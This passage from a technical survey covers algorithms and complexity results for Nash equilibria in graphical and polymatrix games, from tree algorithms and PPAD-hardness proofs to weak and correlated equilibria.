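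That is right only if k has a fixed limit. Since 1/τ is at least 2^k, the running time includes a factor of at least (2^k)^k. The largest payoff table has N = 2^k entries, so this factor is N^(log N), which grows faster than any fixed power of N. Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, give the running time's dependence on k and ε as (2^k/ε)^k. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^40 for a payoff table of 1,024 numbers. A 2014 algorithm by Ortiz used a coarser grid and reduced the dependence to (k/ε)^k, which for the same k and ε is 10^20, still far too large to be practical.

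Ortiz and Irfan removed the exponent k by rounding payoffs as well as probabilities. In a polymatrix game, a player's payoff is a sum over its neighbours, so it can find its best response from the total payoff of each action alone. The algorithm can therefore add the neighbours one at a time and keep only the running totals that are possible so far. Rounding keeps the number of different totals small. Rounding each neighbour's contribution to a multiple of ε/(3k) changes the difference between two actions' total payoffs by at most ε/3.

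In the shared-good game, the running quantity would be a product, because a player needs only the probability that no neighbour provides the good. For a general payoff table, Ortiz and Irfan average over one neighbour's strategy at a time and round after each step.

On a polymatrix tree with m actions per player, the algorithm takes time n(mk/ε)^O(m), where O(m) stands for a fixed multiple of m. For general graphical games on trees, the bound is n(mk/ε)^(3m+2) times the square of the payoff table's size. If m is fixed, both bounds are polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, so the algorithm is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, the first for either kind of game.

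The condition on m is hard to avoid. Two players joined by an edge already form a tree, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved that two-player games with no limit on the number of actions have no such scheme unless every problem in PPAD, the class that captures the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium, can be solved in polynomial time.

### Exact equilibria as unions of rectangles

An exact table covers a continuum of probabilities but can have a finite description. A player with two actions either strictly prefers one or is indifferent, and an indifferent player may use any probability. In A's table for the shared-good game, the pairs with an entry of 1 therefore form three line segments. Kearns and colleagues showed that for two-action games on any tree, such pairs form a finite number of rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, counting segments and points as rectangles.

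With C as the root of the same game, B has to combine A's table with C's unknown strategy. Let w be the probability that C provides. B's table then has four segments:

- B holds back for certain, whatever w is, and A provides.
- B provides for certain, w is at most 1/2, and A holds back.
- B provides with probability 1/2, w is at most 1/2, and A provides with probability 1 − 1/(2(1 − w)).
- C provides with probability exactly 1/2, B provides with any probability from 1/2 to 1, and A holds back.

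C keeps only the pairs in which it is also best-responding. This leaves the same two pure equilibria and the same curve as before, because the choice of root affects the intermediate tables but not the answer.

In general, V takes one rectangle from each outer neighbour's table and finds the values of w for which it could be indifferent. The difference between its two payoffs is linear in each neighbour's probability, so its extreme values occur at the corners of the region those rectangles form. The suitable values of w therefore form at most two intervals, so each combination of rectangles produces at most two new ones. A player at the edge of the tree starts with at most three rectangles, and the number at the root can reach 3^n for n players. The witness lists may be infinite, so the algorithm computes a witness only when it needs one on the return pass.

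### A fast exact algorithm that failed

Later in 2001, the same three researchers claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for exact equilibria in *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games* (Littman, Kearns and Singh, 2001). Instead of a full table, V sends W a policy that assigns V one value of v for each w, so the algorithm no longer represents every equilibrium. The policy is a step function, except that at each jump, or breakpoint, V can play any value between the two steps. To build it, V starts at w = 0, keeps one value for as long as that value works, and then switches to whichever value works up to the largest w. Littman and colleagues argued that V's policy has at most two more breakpoints than the policies V receives have in total, which would give a running time of about n² log n + n²2^k.

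Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, showed that the output is not always an equilibrium. A path of three players, A, B and C, with C as the root, illustrates how the method can fail. Let u, v and w be the probabilities with which A, B and C play action 1. A gains 1/2 − v by playing 1 instead of 0, B gains 3/4 − u/2 − w, and C gains v − 1/4.

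If B plays 1, A plays 0, and B has no incentive to switch as long as w is at most 3/4. If B plays 0, A plays 1, and B has no incentive to switch as long as w is at least 1/4. B's policy therefore stays at v = 1 until w = 3/4 and then jumps to v = 0. At w = 3/4 it allows every v from 0 to 1.

Under this policy, C can't play either action with certainty. If w = 0 then v = 1, so C prefers action 1, and if w = 1 then v = 0, so C prefers action 0. The algorithm therefore picks the breakpoint, w = 3/4, with v = 1/4 to make C indifferent. A's response to v = 1/4 is u = 1. But B's gain from action 1 is then 3/4 − 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/2, so B should play 0 with certainty. The game's only equilibrium has the same u and v but w = 1/4. The full table would have included that combination, but B's policy excluded it by setting v = 1 for every w below 3/4.

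Elkind and colleagues returned to the full tables and proved that they stay small on a path. For two-action games, their algorithm computes all equilibria in quadratic time if the network is a path, and in polynomial time if no player has more than two neighbours, which also allows cycles. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg explain in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* that the tables stay small because each new player on a path adds at most two distinct values at which the rectangles begin or end.

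On a tree with branches, V may have to combine every rectangle from one neighbour with every rectangle from another, so the number of rectangles can multiply. Elkind and colleagues proved that any two-pass algorithm of this type takes exponential time on some trees, even if no player has more than a fixed number of neighbours and the trees have pathwidth 2. (Pathwidth is defined like treewidth, but the bags must form a path.) The result doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of a different kind, and whether one exists for two-action games on trees is still open, according to Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020), in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-Hard*.

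### Paths with many actions

Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard on trees when players have up to 20 actions, and on paths when they have up to 400. A pure equilibrium on a path, if one exists, is easy to find however many actions players have, so the difficulty comes from randomising.

The proof builds games whose players carry out arithmetic. Each player along the main path has ten pairs of actions. A side player tries to guess which pair the main player will choose, which forces the main player to give each pair a total probability of 0.1. The split of that 0.1 between the pair's two actions represents a number. The payoffs between successive players force these numbers to follow the steps of a calculation, and the final results feed back into its inputs. An equilibrium therefore gives a fixed point, an input that the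 calculation returns unchanged, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard.

At this stage the network is a path with a side player attached to each player on it. To remove the side players, Deligkas and colleagues merge each one with a player on the path. The merged player chooses an action for both, so it has 20 × 20 = 400 actions.

Ortiz and Irfan's scheme still applies to these games because the number of actions is fixed at 400. Approximate equilibria are therefore easy to compute in the formal sense, even though exact ones are hard. But the exponent in the scheme's running time grows with the number of actions, so with 400 it would be useless in practice.

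### Choosing among equilibria

Because the full tables represent every equilibrium, they can be used to look for a good one. Kearns and colleagues add payoff information to the grid tables. The algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium that nearly maximises a chosen player's payoff, the total payoff, or the worst-off player's payoff, without taking substantially longer. Finding an exact equilibrium that maximises any of these is NP-hard, even in two-player games.

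Elkind and colleagues object to using approximate equilibria for this purpose. Some players may care about small losses, and would then abandon the recommended strategies. An approximate equilibrium may also have a much higher total payoff than any exact one, which makes it a misleading benchmark for what self-interested players can achieve.

However, the best exact equilibrium may require probabilities that can't be written as fractions. Elkind and colleagues constructed a game on a three-player path with whole-number payoffs whose equilibria form a curve, and the total payoff is highest where one player plays one action with probability √5 − 2, or about 0.236. On longer paths, the best equilibrium can require any algebraic number between 0 and 1, meaning any root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Still, every two-action game on a tree has at least one equilibrium in which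 all the probabilities are fractions.

The algorithm therefore looks for an exact equilibrium whose total is within ε of the best. It starts with an evenly spaced grid and adds the values at which the rectangles begin or end. Rounding each player's strategy down to the nearest point on this enlarged grid never moves a pair of neighbours out of its rectangle, so the rounded strategies are still an exact equilibrium. If the spacing is small, the total hardly changes. The algorithm can then search the grid for the best equilibrium, one player at a time.

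On a path, this takes time proportional to n⁴P³/ε³, where P is the largest payoff in absolute value. It also works on trees with bounded degree if the tables stay small. Similar algorithms give every player close to a required minimum payoff, if some equilibrium meets all the minimums. Others nearly maximise the lowest payoff or find an equilibrium in which players' payoffs are close together.

These aims can conflict, as they do in the shared-good game on the path A, B, C. The total payoff is highest when B provides alone. The lowest payoff is 0.5 in every equilibrium, so maximising it rules none of them out. Making payoffs equal selects the mixed equilibria, in which everyone gets 0.5. But A and C would both be better off if B provided alone, and B would be no worse off.

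### Merging players to remove cycles

TreeNash relies on each branch having a single connection to the rest of the network, which isn't the case in networks with cycles. Kearns and colleagues suggest merging players until the network becomes a tree. For example, merging B and D in a cycle A, B, C, D leaves a path with the merged player in the middle. B and D still randomise independently, and the algorithm has to check that each is best-responding to A and C, and also to the other if B and D affect each other.

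The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. In a 10-by-10 grid, for example, one could merge each row into a group, leaving a path of 10 groups. A table between two neighbouring rows would then cover 20 players' probabilities. Even if players used only multiples of 0.1, the table would have 11^20 entries, or about 7 × 10^20. Kearns and colleagues left open how best to choose the groups.

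### NashProp

NashProp, an algorithm by Ortiz and Kearns that Blum and colleagues list among the earlier approximate methods, keeps the players separate. With cycles, the network has no outer edge to start from, so every player sends every neighbour a table whose entries all start at 1. The players then update their tables repeatedly. An entry changes to 0 if no strategies for the sender's other neighbours are both allowed by their current tables and make the sender's own strategy an approximate best response.

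Entries never change back to 1, so the updates eventually stop. The updates never remove an approximate equilibrium on the grid, because its strategies always support one another. On a tree, the remaining entries are the same as TreeNash's.

On a cycle, some surviving entries may not belong to any equilibrium. Suppose again that B wants to copy A, C wants to copy B, and A wants to do the opposite of C, and that the grid contains only the probabilities 0 and 1. For either of its actions, each player can find compatible actions for its two neighbours, so both actions survive for every player even though the game has no pure equilibrium. NashProp therefore needs a second phase, in which players try specific strategies and backtrack when they find a conflict. This search can take exponential time.

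### Following an equilibrium as the game changes

Blum and colleagues took a different approach, which works on any network and aims for an exact equilibrium. They adapted a method by Govindan and Wilson that first gives each player a bonus for choosing certain actions, large enough that the player's best action no longer depends on what anyone else does. This altered game has one obvious equilibrium. The algorithm then changes the bonuses gradually and adjusts the strategies so that they remain an equilibrium throughout. The bonuses sometimes have to rise again before they can fall further. When they reach zero, the strategies are an equilibrium of the original game.

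At each step the algorithm calculates how a small change in any player's strategy would affect the payoff from every action of every other player. In a graphical game most of these effects are zero, because most pairs of players are not neighbours, and the rest can be calculated from the small local tables. The time for one step grows with the cube of the total number of actions and doesn't depend on treewidth.

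The experiments compared two versions of the method with an approximate algorithm by Vickrey and Koller, using four kinds of game with three actions per player. One version was the basic method, and the other began with a quick approximation of the game by polymatrix games. There were 20 games of each size, with up to 45 players.

| Network and payoffs | How the continuation method compared with Vickrey and Koller's algorithm | Average ε of Vickrey and Koller's equilibria |
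|---|---|---|
| Road, rock-paper-scissors with each neighbour | Much faster with the quick start | about 0.0001 |
| Road, random payoffs | Faster on small games, slower on large ones | 0.01 |
| Ring, random payoffs | Faster up to 20–30 players, then slower | 0.03 |
| Square grid, random payoffs | Much faster | 0.01 |

The continuation method's equilibria had errors of at most 10^−12, close to machine precision. Its advantage on square grids, where treewidth is large, fits the theory.

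In 29% of the games, the algorithm seemed to be stuck in a loop and had to restart from a new random point. Those games needed 2.2 restarts on average, and some of the largest needed eight or nine. The basic version always found an equilibrium within ten restarts. The version with the quick start did not in ten road games and eight ring games, all with random payoffs.

In theory, the route always leads to an equilibrium and never loops. Blum and colleagues attribute the loops to numerical errors that took the algorithm off the route. However, the route isn't guaranteed to be short, so the number of steps has no polynomial bound, even though each step takes fairly little computation.

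The method also does not show whether it has found every equilibrium. Blum and colleagues ran the quick-start version ten times on each of ten random ring games of each size. In small games it soon stopped finding new equilibria, but in large ones almost every run found more. They also proved that deciding whether a graphical game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even if each player has two actions and at most four others affect its payoff.

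## Why finding an equilibrium is hard in general

The fast methods for finding mixed equilibria only work on networks close to a tree, and the continuation method may have to follow a very long path. No known algorithm quickly finds even an approximate equilibrium of every graphical game, and there is good evidence that none exists. This evidence can't take the same form as the evidence about pure equilibria, because a mixed equilibrium always exists.

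### Searching for something that must exist

Gottlob and colleagues' reduction from 3SAT relies on some games having no pure equilibrium, so it fails for mixed equilibria, which always exist.

A less direct link to 3SAT is also unlikely. Suppose a fast procedure could turn each 3SAT problem into a game, and turn any approximate equilibrium of that game into either a solution to the problem or a correct answer that none exists. For an unsolvable problem, the equilibrium would then be a short, quickly checkable proof of unsolvability. Few researchers believe that every unsolvable 3SAT problem has such a proof.

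Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in the early 1990s for search problems of this kind. The name stands for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", and the standard problem in the class is End of the Line. Its input is two circuits, S and P, that each take and return a string of n bits. Each string is a point in a directed graph, with an arrow from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated points. A path starts at the all-zero string, and the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends.

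Such a point must exist. The path from the all-zero string can't continue forever, because there are only 2^n points, and it can't revisit a point, because some point would then have two incoming arrows. But following the path to its end may take far too long. With 100 bits there are about 10^30 points, and a computer that checked a billion a second could need 40 trillion years.

PPAD contains every search problem that one can quickly convert into End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD quickly converts into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) call it conventional wisdom that End of the Line takes exponential time. Researchers have proved this for algorithms that can run the circuits but not look inside them. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness,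 because a fast algorithm for 3SAT would also solve End of the Line, but a fast algorithm for End of the Line may not solve 3SAT.

The connection with games comes from Nash's proof, which relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. According to that theorem, any continuous map from a triangle to itself leaves some point where it is, and the same holds in higher dimensions. One can look for a nearly fixed point by dividing the triangle into many small ones and giving each corner one of three colours, depending on the direction in which the map moves it. A small triangle with all three colours contains a point that hardly moves. One can search for such a triangle by entering from outside through a red-blue edge, meaning one with a red end and a blue end, and then leaving each small triangle through its other red-blue edge. No small triangle has more than two such edges, so the walk never branches,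 and it can stop inside only at a triangle with all three colours. Sperner's lemma guarantees that such a triangle exists, and the walk is a case of End of the Line.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) examines whether Nash's proof that equilibria exist had to rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for graphical games and for three-player normal-form games when the allowed error is tiny. Finding equilibria is therefore as hard as finding Brouwer fixed points in general.

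### Players as logic gates

To prove that a class of games is PPAD-hard, one builds games whose players carry out a calculation. The simplest known way starts from Pure-Circuit, a problem introduced in *PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022). Each node in a circuit takes the value 0, 1 or ⊥ ("neither"). Each node is the output of exactly one gate, and the gates may form cycles. The task is to find values that satisfy every gate.

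In the corresponding game, every node is a player with two actions, "zero" and "one". A player who chooses zero with certainty represents the value 0, a player who chooses one with certainty represents 1, and a player who randomises represents ⊥. A NOT gate with input u and output v needs only a payoff table for v:

| | u plays zero | u plays one |
|---|---|---|
| v plays zero | 0 | 1 |
| v plays one | 1 | 0 |

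In a well-supported ε-equilibrium with ε below 1, no player uses an action whose payoff is 1 lower than the other action's. Therefore, v must play one if u plays zero, and zero if u plays one. If u randomises, the gate allows any value for v.

For an AND gate with inputs u and v, the output player w has this table:

| | u and v both play one | At least one plays zero |
|---|---|---|
| w plays zero | 0 | 1 |
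| w plays one | 1 | 0 |

If u plays zero for certain, w must play zero even if v randomises. Deligkas and colleagues call this property robustness, and the hardness proof depends on it.

Circuits with only NOT and AND gates are easy to solve, because giving every node the value ⊥ satisfies them. This works even for three NOT gates in a cycle, which have no solution in 0s and 1s. The PURIFY gate, which has one input and two outputs, rules out this assignment. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1, but the gate doesn't fix which output or which value.

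Deligkas and colleagues begin the PURIFY gadget in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* with d players who each want to copy the input player u. An example with two copies shows how such a gadget can work. The first output player, v, earns 1 for playing one if at least one copy plays one, and for playing zero if neither does. The second, w, earns 1 for playing one if both copies do, and for playing zero otherwise. All other payoffs are 0.

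If u doesn't randomise, the copies repeat its action, and so do v and w. If u randomises, the copies may do anything. Let q0 be the probability that both play zero and q1 the probability that both play one.

1. Player v expects q0 from zero and 1 − q0 from one. It can use both actions only if these differ by at most ε, so q0 must be at least (1 − ε)/2.
2. In the same way, w can use both actions only if q1 is at least (1 − ε)/2.
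3. If the copies play one with probabilities p1 and p2, then q0·q1 = p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2), which is at most 1/16. So q0 and q1 can't both be above 1/4.
4. If ε is below 1/2, then (1 − ε)/2 is above 1/4, and at least one of v and w can't randomise.

The gadget works for a wider range of ε if we reduce two rewards to slightly more than ε: v's reward for playing zero when both copies play zero, and w's reward for playing one when both copies play one. These rewards are still large enough to make v and w repeat an input that is certain. The bound in the first two steps rises almost to (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is above 1/4 for every ε below 0.6. With d copies, 1/4 becomes 1/2^d, and the gadget works for every ε below 1 − 2/(2^d + 1).

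A circuit with feedback can now become a game. In one such circuit, a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOT gate takes v as input and outputs u. If u is 0, then v is 0 and the NOT gate requires u to be 1, which is a contradiction. Setting u to 1 fails in the same way, so u must be ⊥. Then v must also be ⊥, because otherwise the NOT gate would force u to be 0 or 1. PURIFY therefore requires w to be 0 or 1.

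The game has five players: u, its two copies, v and w. With the original payoffs, u and v each play one with probability 1/2 in every exact equilibrium. The copies play one with probabilities p1 and p2 that satisfy (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 1/2, which is the curve of mixed equilibria from the shared-good game. The probability that both copies play one is then at most 0.09, so w plays zero.

Deligkas and colleagues used a much larger feedback loop to prove that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete. Their circuit starts with a point in a high-dimensional version of Sperner's colouring problem, computes the point's colour and feeds back a correction. The circuit's values are consistent only if the point is a solution.

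Some of the bits describing the point may be ⊥, so a tree of PURIFY gates makes many copies of the point, most of which consist entirely of 0s and 1s. The feedback step must also sort the results from these copies. The gates can't do this perfectly, but it is enough to sort the 0s and 1s correctly, which robust gates make possible. Weakening any of the gates' requirements makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

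### From tiny errors to large ones

Daskalakis and colleagues' earlier gadgets did arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1, each represented by a player's probability of playing one. To make y's number half of x's, for example, one can add a player z whose expected payoff is half of x's number for playing zero and y's number for playing one. Player y does better by playing the opposite of z. Suppose the game is in a well-supported ε-equilibrium. If y's number is more than ε too high, z must play one, so y must play zero. But then y's number is 0, which cannot be too high. If y's number is more than ε too low, z must play zero, so y must play one. But then y's number is 1, which cannot be too low. So y's number is within ε of half of x's.

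Small errors add up when many gates use the same number. If a tree of copying gadgets supplies n gates, the number passes through about log n copies, so an error of ε per copy can grow to about ε log n. Daskalakis and colleagues avoided this problem by making ε exponentially small. Chen, Deng and Teng then proved hardness when ε shrinks only polynomially, like 1/n, including for polymatrix games with two actions.

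Rubinstein proved in 2015 that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is hard for some constant ε, even in polymatrix games where every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Babichenko and colleagues describe how the circuit keeps errors from growing. It converts a number into a string of about 1/ε bits, copies the bits with logical gates, whose errors do not accumulate, and then rebuilds the number.

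The result was surprising given what was known about two-player games. An algorithm by Lipton and colleagues finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions in time n^O(log n) for any fixed ε, which is only slightly more than polynomial. A similar hardness result for two players would therefore mean that every PPAD problem could be solved about as fast.

Rubinstein's proof doesn't give a value for ε, and any value extracted from it would be extremely small. Deligkas and colleagues point out that the proof left open the possibility of a fast algorithm for ε = 0.001, which would probably be accurate enough for most practical needs. Pure-Circuit ruled this out by proving that, in two-action polymatrix games, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is hard for every ε below 0.088 and finding a well-supported equilibrium is hard for every ε below 1/3.

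Much of the older work starts from generalized circuits, which have nine kinds of arithmetic and logical gates, each of which must be correct to within ε. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that this problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards. Stronger hardness results for games therefore have to start from a different problem, such as Pure-Circuit.

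### Exact thresholds with two actions

If every player in a two-action game tosses a fair coin, each plays a best response at least half the time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by switching, so the profile is a 1/2-Nash equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/2, so this trivial method is the best possible in general. The hardness result also holds for games with more than two actions, since one can add copies of the original two.

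For well-supported equilibria, the threshold for ε is 1 − 2/(2^d + 1), where d ≥ 2 is the maximum in-degree. This is 0.6 for d = 2 and about 0.78 for d = 3. The problem is PPAD-complete below the threshold, and a simple algorithm solves it at the threshold. The threshold approaches 1 as d grows, so without a limit on in-degree, the problem is hard for every constant ε below 1.

The algorithm sets ε to the threshold and looks for a player with an ε-dominant action, meaning one that is at most ε worse than the other action whatever the in-neighbours do. It fixes that action, simplifies the payoff tables of the players affected, and repeats. When no such player is left, each remaining player plays each of their two actions with probability 1/2.

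The fixed players meet the requirement by definition. Suppose a remaining player has k unfixed in-neighbours, where k is at most d. For each of these neighbours' 2^k action combinations a, let f(a) be the player's payoff from action zero minus its payoff from action one. Every f(a) is between −1 and 1. f(a) is above ε for some combination because action one is not ε-dominant, and below −ε for another because action zero is not ε-dominant.

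All 2^k combinations are equally likely. At least one value of f is below −ε and the others are at most 1, so the average is less than

(2^k − 1 − ε)/2^k = 1 − (1 + ε)/2^k ≤ 1 − (1 + ε)/2^d.

At ε = 1 − 2/(2^d + 1), the right-hand side equals ε. When d = 2, for example, ε is 0.6 and the right-hand side is 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.6. By the same argument with the signs reversed, the average is above −ε. The two actions' expected payoffs therefore differ by less than ε, and the player may use both.

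The same method also achieves ε below 1/2 for ordinary ε-Nash equilibria when in-degrees are small. A player who tosses a fair coin loses half the difference between its two actions' expected payoffs. With d = 2 this loss is at most (1 − (1 + ε)/4)/2, which equals ε at ε = 1/3. Games that are hard for ε close to 1/2 must therefore have players with many in-neighbours.

In polymatrix games, the well-supported threshold is 1/3 however many neighbours the players have. The payoff difference f is the sum of one contribution from each neighbour. If every neighbour switches action, each contribution changes to its other value, so f(a) plus f at the opposite combination is always twice the average of f. If f is below −ε at some combination, it is at most 1 at the opposite one, so the average is below (1 − ε)/2. This bound equals ε when ε = 1/3. For an ε-Nash equilibrium the loss is half as large,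 so the bound is (1 − ε)/4, which equals ε when ε = 1/5.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos improved the second figure slightly in October 2026, with an algorithm that finds a 0.191-Nash equilibrium. The exact threshold is still unknown.

| Two-action game | Notion of equilibrium | PPAD-complete for constant ε below | Fast algorithm for ε = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical, any in-degree | ε-Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 |
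| Graphical, in-degree at most 2 | well-supported | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Graphical, in-degree at most 3 | well-supported | about 0.78 | about 0.78 |
| Polymatrix | ε-Nash | 0.088 | 0.191 |
| Polymatrix | well-supported | 1/3 | 1/3 |

These guarantees are poor, because a player who could gain 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a strong reason to switch. Particular games can be much easier. For the shared-good game on directed networks with a cost of 0.5 and at most two in-neighbours, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos can find a well-supported equilibrium with ε of about 0.119, or an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about 0.058.

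### Satisfying most of the players

All these results require every player to be nearly satisfied. Babichenko and colleagues asked whether it is easier to satisfy only most of them. In an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium, at most a fraction δ of the players can gain more than ε by switching strategies. With δ = 0.01, up to one player in a hundred could gain any amount by switching.

The gate gadgets don't settle this question. In the five-player game above, ignoring u's payoff alone breaks the feedback loop, so the other four players can easily best-respond. For weak equilibria to be hard to find, a circuit's feedback has to persist when any small fraction of its gates fail.

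Babichenko and colleagues proposed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which states that for some constants ε and δ above 0, there is a quasilinear reduction from End of the Line to the problem of giving values to a generalized circuit so that all but a fraction δ of its gates are correct to within ε. "Quasilinear" means that a problem of size n becomes a circuit of size at most n times a power of log n.

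The name refers to probabilistically checkable proofs. The PCP theorem for NP shows that proofs can be written so that a checker can test them by reading a few randomly chosen places. Weak equilibria can be checked in a similar way. If more than a fraction δ of the players are dissatisfied, a random sample of a few times 1/δ players will probably include one of them. In the usual setting, a checker can reject a badly garbled proof. PPAD problems always have a solution, so it is less clear what rejection would mean, and this made the older techniques hard to transfer.

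The conjecture carries over to graphical games. Each gate becomes a gadget with a fixed number of players, so if few players are dissatisfied, few gates fail. Conversely, a fixed number of gates can compute a player's approximate best response. If the conjecture holds, weak equilibria are hard to find for some constants ε and δ, even in polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per player. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) also states the conjecture for Pure-Circuit, where a solution may violate a fraction δ of the gates.

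On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the quasilinear version, titled "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). An internal model produced the proof, which is one of the 372 results that Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has released Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. Lean is a language in which a computer can check each step. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the proof but still treats the conjecture as an assumption.

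The conjecture requires only that suitable constants exist, and they could be extremely small. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos list proving hardness for an explicit value of δ as an open problem. They also proved upper limits on δ. For generalized circuits, a fast algorithm exists for every constant ε above 0 and every δ above 1/5. For versions of Pure-Circuit in which each node feeds exactly one gate, a fast algorithm exists for every δ above 1/8.

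Their method removes players to break up the feedback. In a network with maximum in-degree two, let n be the number of players and n2 the number with exactly two in-neighbours. For any whole number λ of at least one, the method can remove at most n2/4 + 4n/(λ + 1) players so that the remaining feedback loops lie within separate groups of at most λ players. Influence between groups then runs in only one direction. The algorithm lets the removed players choose any action and solves the groups in order, using exhaustive search within each, so only the removed players may be dissatisfied.

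With 1,000 players and λ = 399, at most 250 + 10 = 260 players are dissatisfied. If λ grows in proportion to log n, the search still takes polynomial time, and the guaranteed fraction of satisfied players approaches three quarters as the network grows. The satisfied players best-respond exactly in polymatrix games with a fixed number of actions, and to within any fixed tolerance in other graphical games.

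Exhaustive search over groups of 399 players is impossible in practice, and limiting the groups to 19 raises the second term to a fifth of all players. In some networks with maximum in-degree two, breaking up the feedback requires removing about 8% of the players, even if the remaining groups are allowed to be quite large.

For generalized circuits, the limit of 1/5 comes from combining this method with a cruder one. Let N be the total number of gates, N1 the number with one input and N2 the number with two. Removing gates leaves at most about N2/4 failures. Setting every variable to 0, except those with a prescribed constant value, leaves at most N1 failures, because every two-input gate is satisfied when all its variables are 0. At least one of the two methods leaves at most about N/5 failures, since otherwise N2 would be above 4N/5 and N1 above N/5, and their sum would exceed N.

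### Lower bounds on running time

Babichenko and colleagues wanted weak equilibria mainly for a result about two-player games. Their construction starts with a polymatrix game that has two sides of n players each, where every player's neighbours are on the opposite side. Two new players each control one side, which is divided into about √n blocks. Each new player picks one block and an action for each player in it. Additional hide-and-seek games make the new players choose their blocks almost uniformly. Any one block is therefore rarely chosen, so giving a few of the original players poor actions barely affects the new players' payoffs. This is why an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game gives only a weak equilibrium of the original.

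Each new player has about N = 2^√n actions, so 2^n equals N^(log N). If finding weak equilibria takes time close to 2^n, then finding approximate equilibria of two-player games takes time close to N^(log N), so Lipton and colleagues' algorithm is essentially the best possible. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* relies on the same kind of assumption about weak equilibria in polymatrix games with degree three and two actions per player.

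This argument needs more than the PCP theorem for PPAD. It also assumes that End of the Line takes time close to 2^n, a conjecture modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of that hypothesis. The manuscript and a Lean version are public, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

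If the hypothesis is false, the PPAD-completeness results and Lampis and Lu's W[1]-hardness result still hold, because none of them depends on it. The bounds of about 2^n for weak equilibria and N^(log N) for two-player games hold only if the conjecture about End of the Line is still true. One can write End of the Line as a 3SAT formula not much longer than its circuits, so a 3SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^0.9) steps would disprove the conjecture, while one that saved only logarithmic factors in the exponent would not.

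### Hard games and real networks

Like the hardness results for pure equilibria, PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case. We can't infer from it how many games are hard or how long an algorithm takes on a network of 50 players. The hard games encode long calculations with feedback, and there is no particular reason to expect the incentives of neighbouring landowners or friends to do the same. Players in an undirected shared-good game reach a pure equilibrium by responding one at a time. Blum and colleagues also found very accurate equilibria in many random games with up to 45 players.

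Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when each player has only two actions and three neighbours, and each player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour. A network that resembles a tree helps more than these restrictions do, but exact equilibria can be hard to find even on a path if players have many actions.

The results also suggest that players may not reach an equilibrium quickly by themselves. If they adjusted their strategies by a rule that a computer can simulate quickly, and the rule always led to an approximate equilibrium within a polynomial number of steps, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem. So unless all of PPAD is easy, every such rule takes a very long time on some networks, and a Nash equilibrium is a doubtful prediction there. An economist who uses Nash equilibrium for a particular network needs some reason to think that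 the network isn't one of these, such as a tree-like shape or strategic complements. The economist could instead predict a correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute.

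## Correlated equilibrium, and zero-sum networks

Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed a less restrictive notion, the correlated equilibrium, in which their actions may depend on a shared random signal. A mediator draws an action profile from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when everyone else obeys.

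Let P(s) be the probability of profile s, and let u_i(a′, s) be player i's payoff if it plays a′ while the others play as in s. For every player i and every pair of actions a and a′, the definition requires

Σ P(s) · [u_i(s) − u_i(a′, s)] ≥ 0, summed over the profiles s in which i plays a.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, so a correlated equilibrium always exists. The inequalities are linear in the probabilities P(s), which makes them much easier to work with than the Nash conditions.

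In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey before they hear the advice. This leaves one inequality for each player i and action a′, which sums the same terms over all profiles. If each player has only two actions, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same, because switching to a′ changes nothing in profiles where the player already plays a′.

### A coin toss between two equilibria

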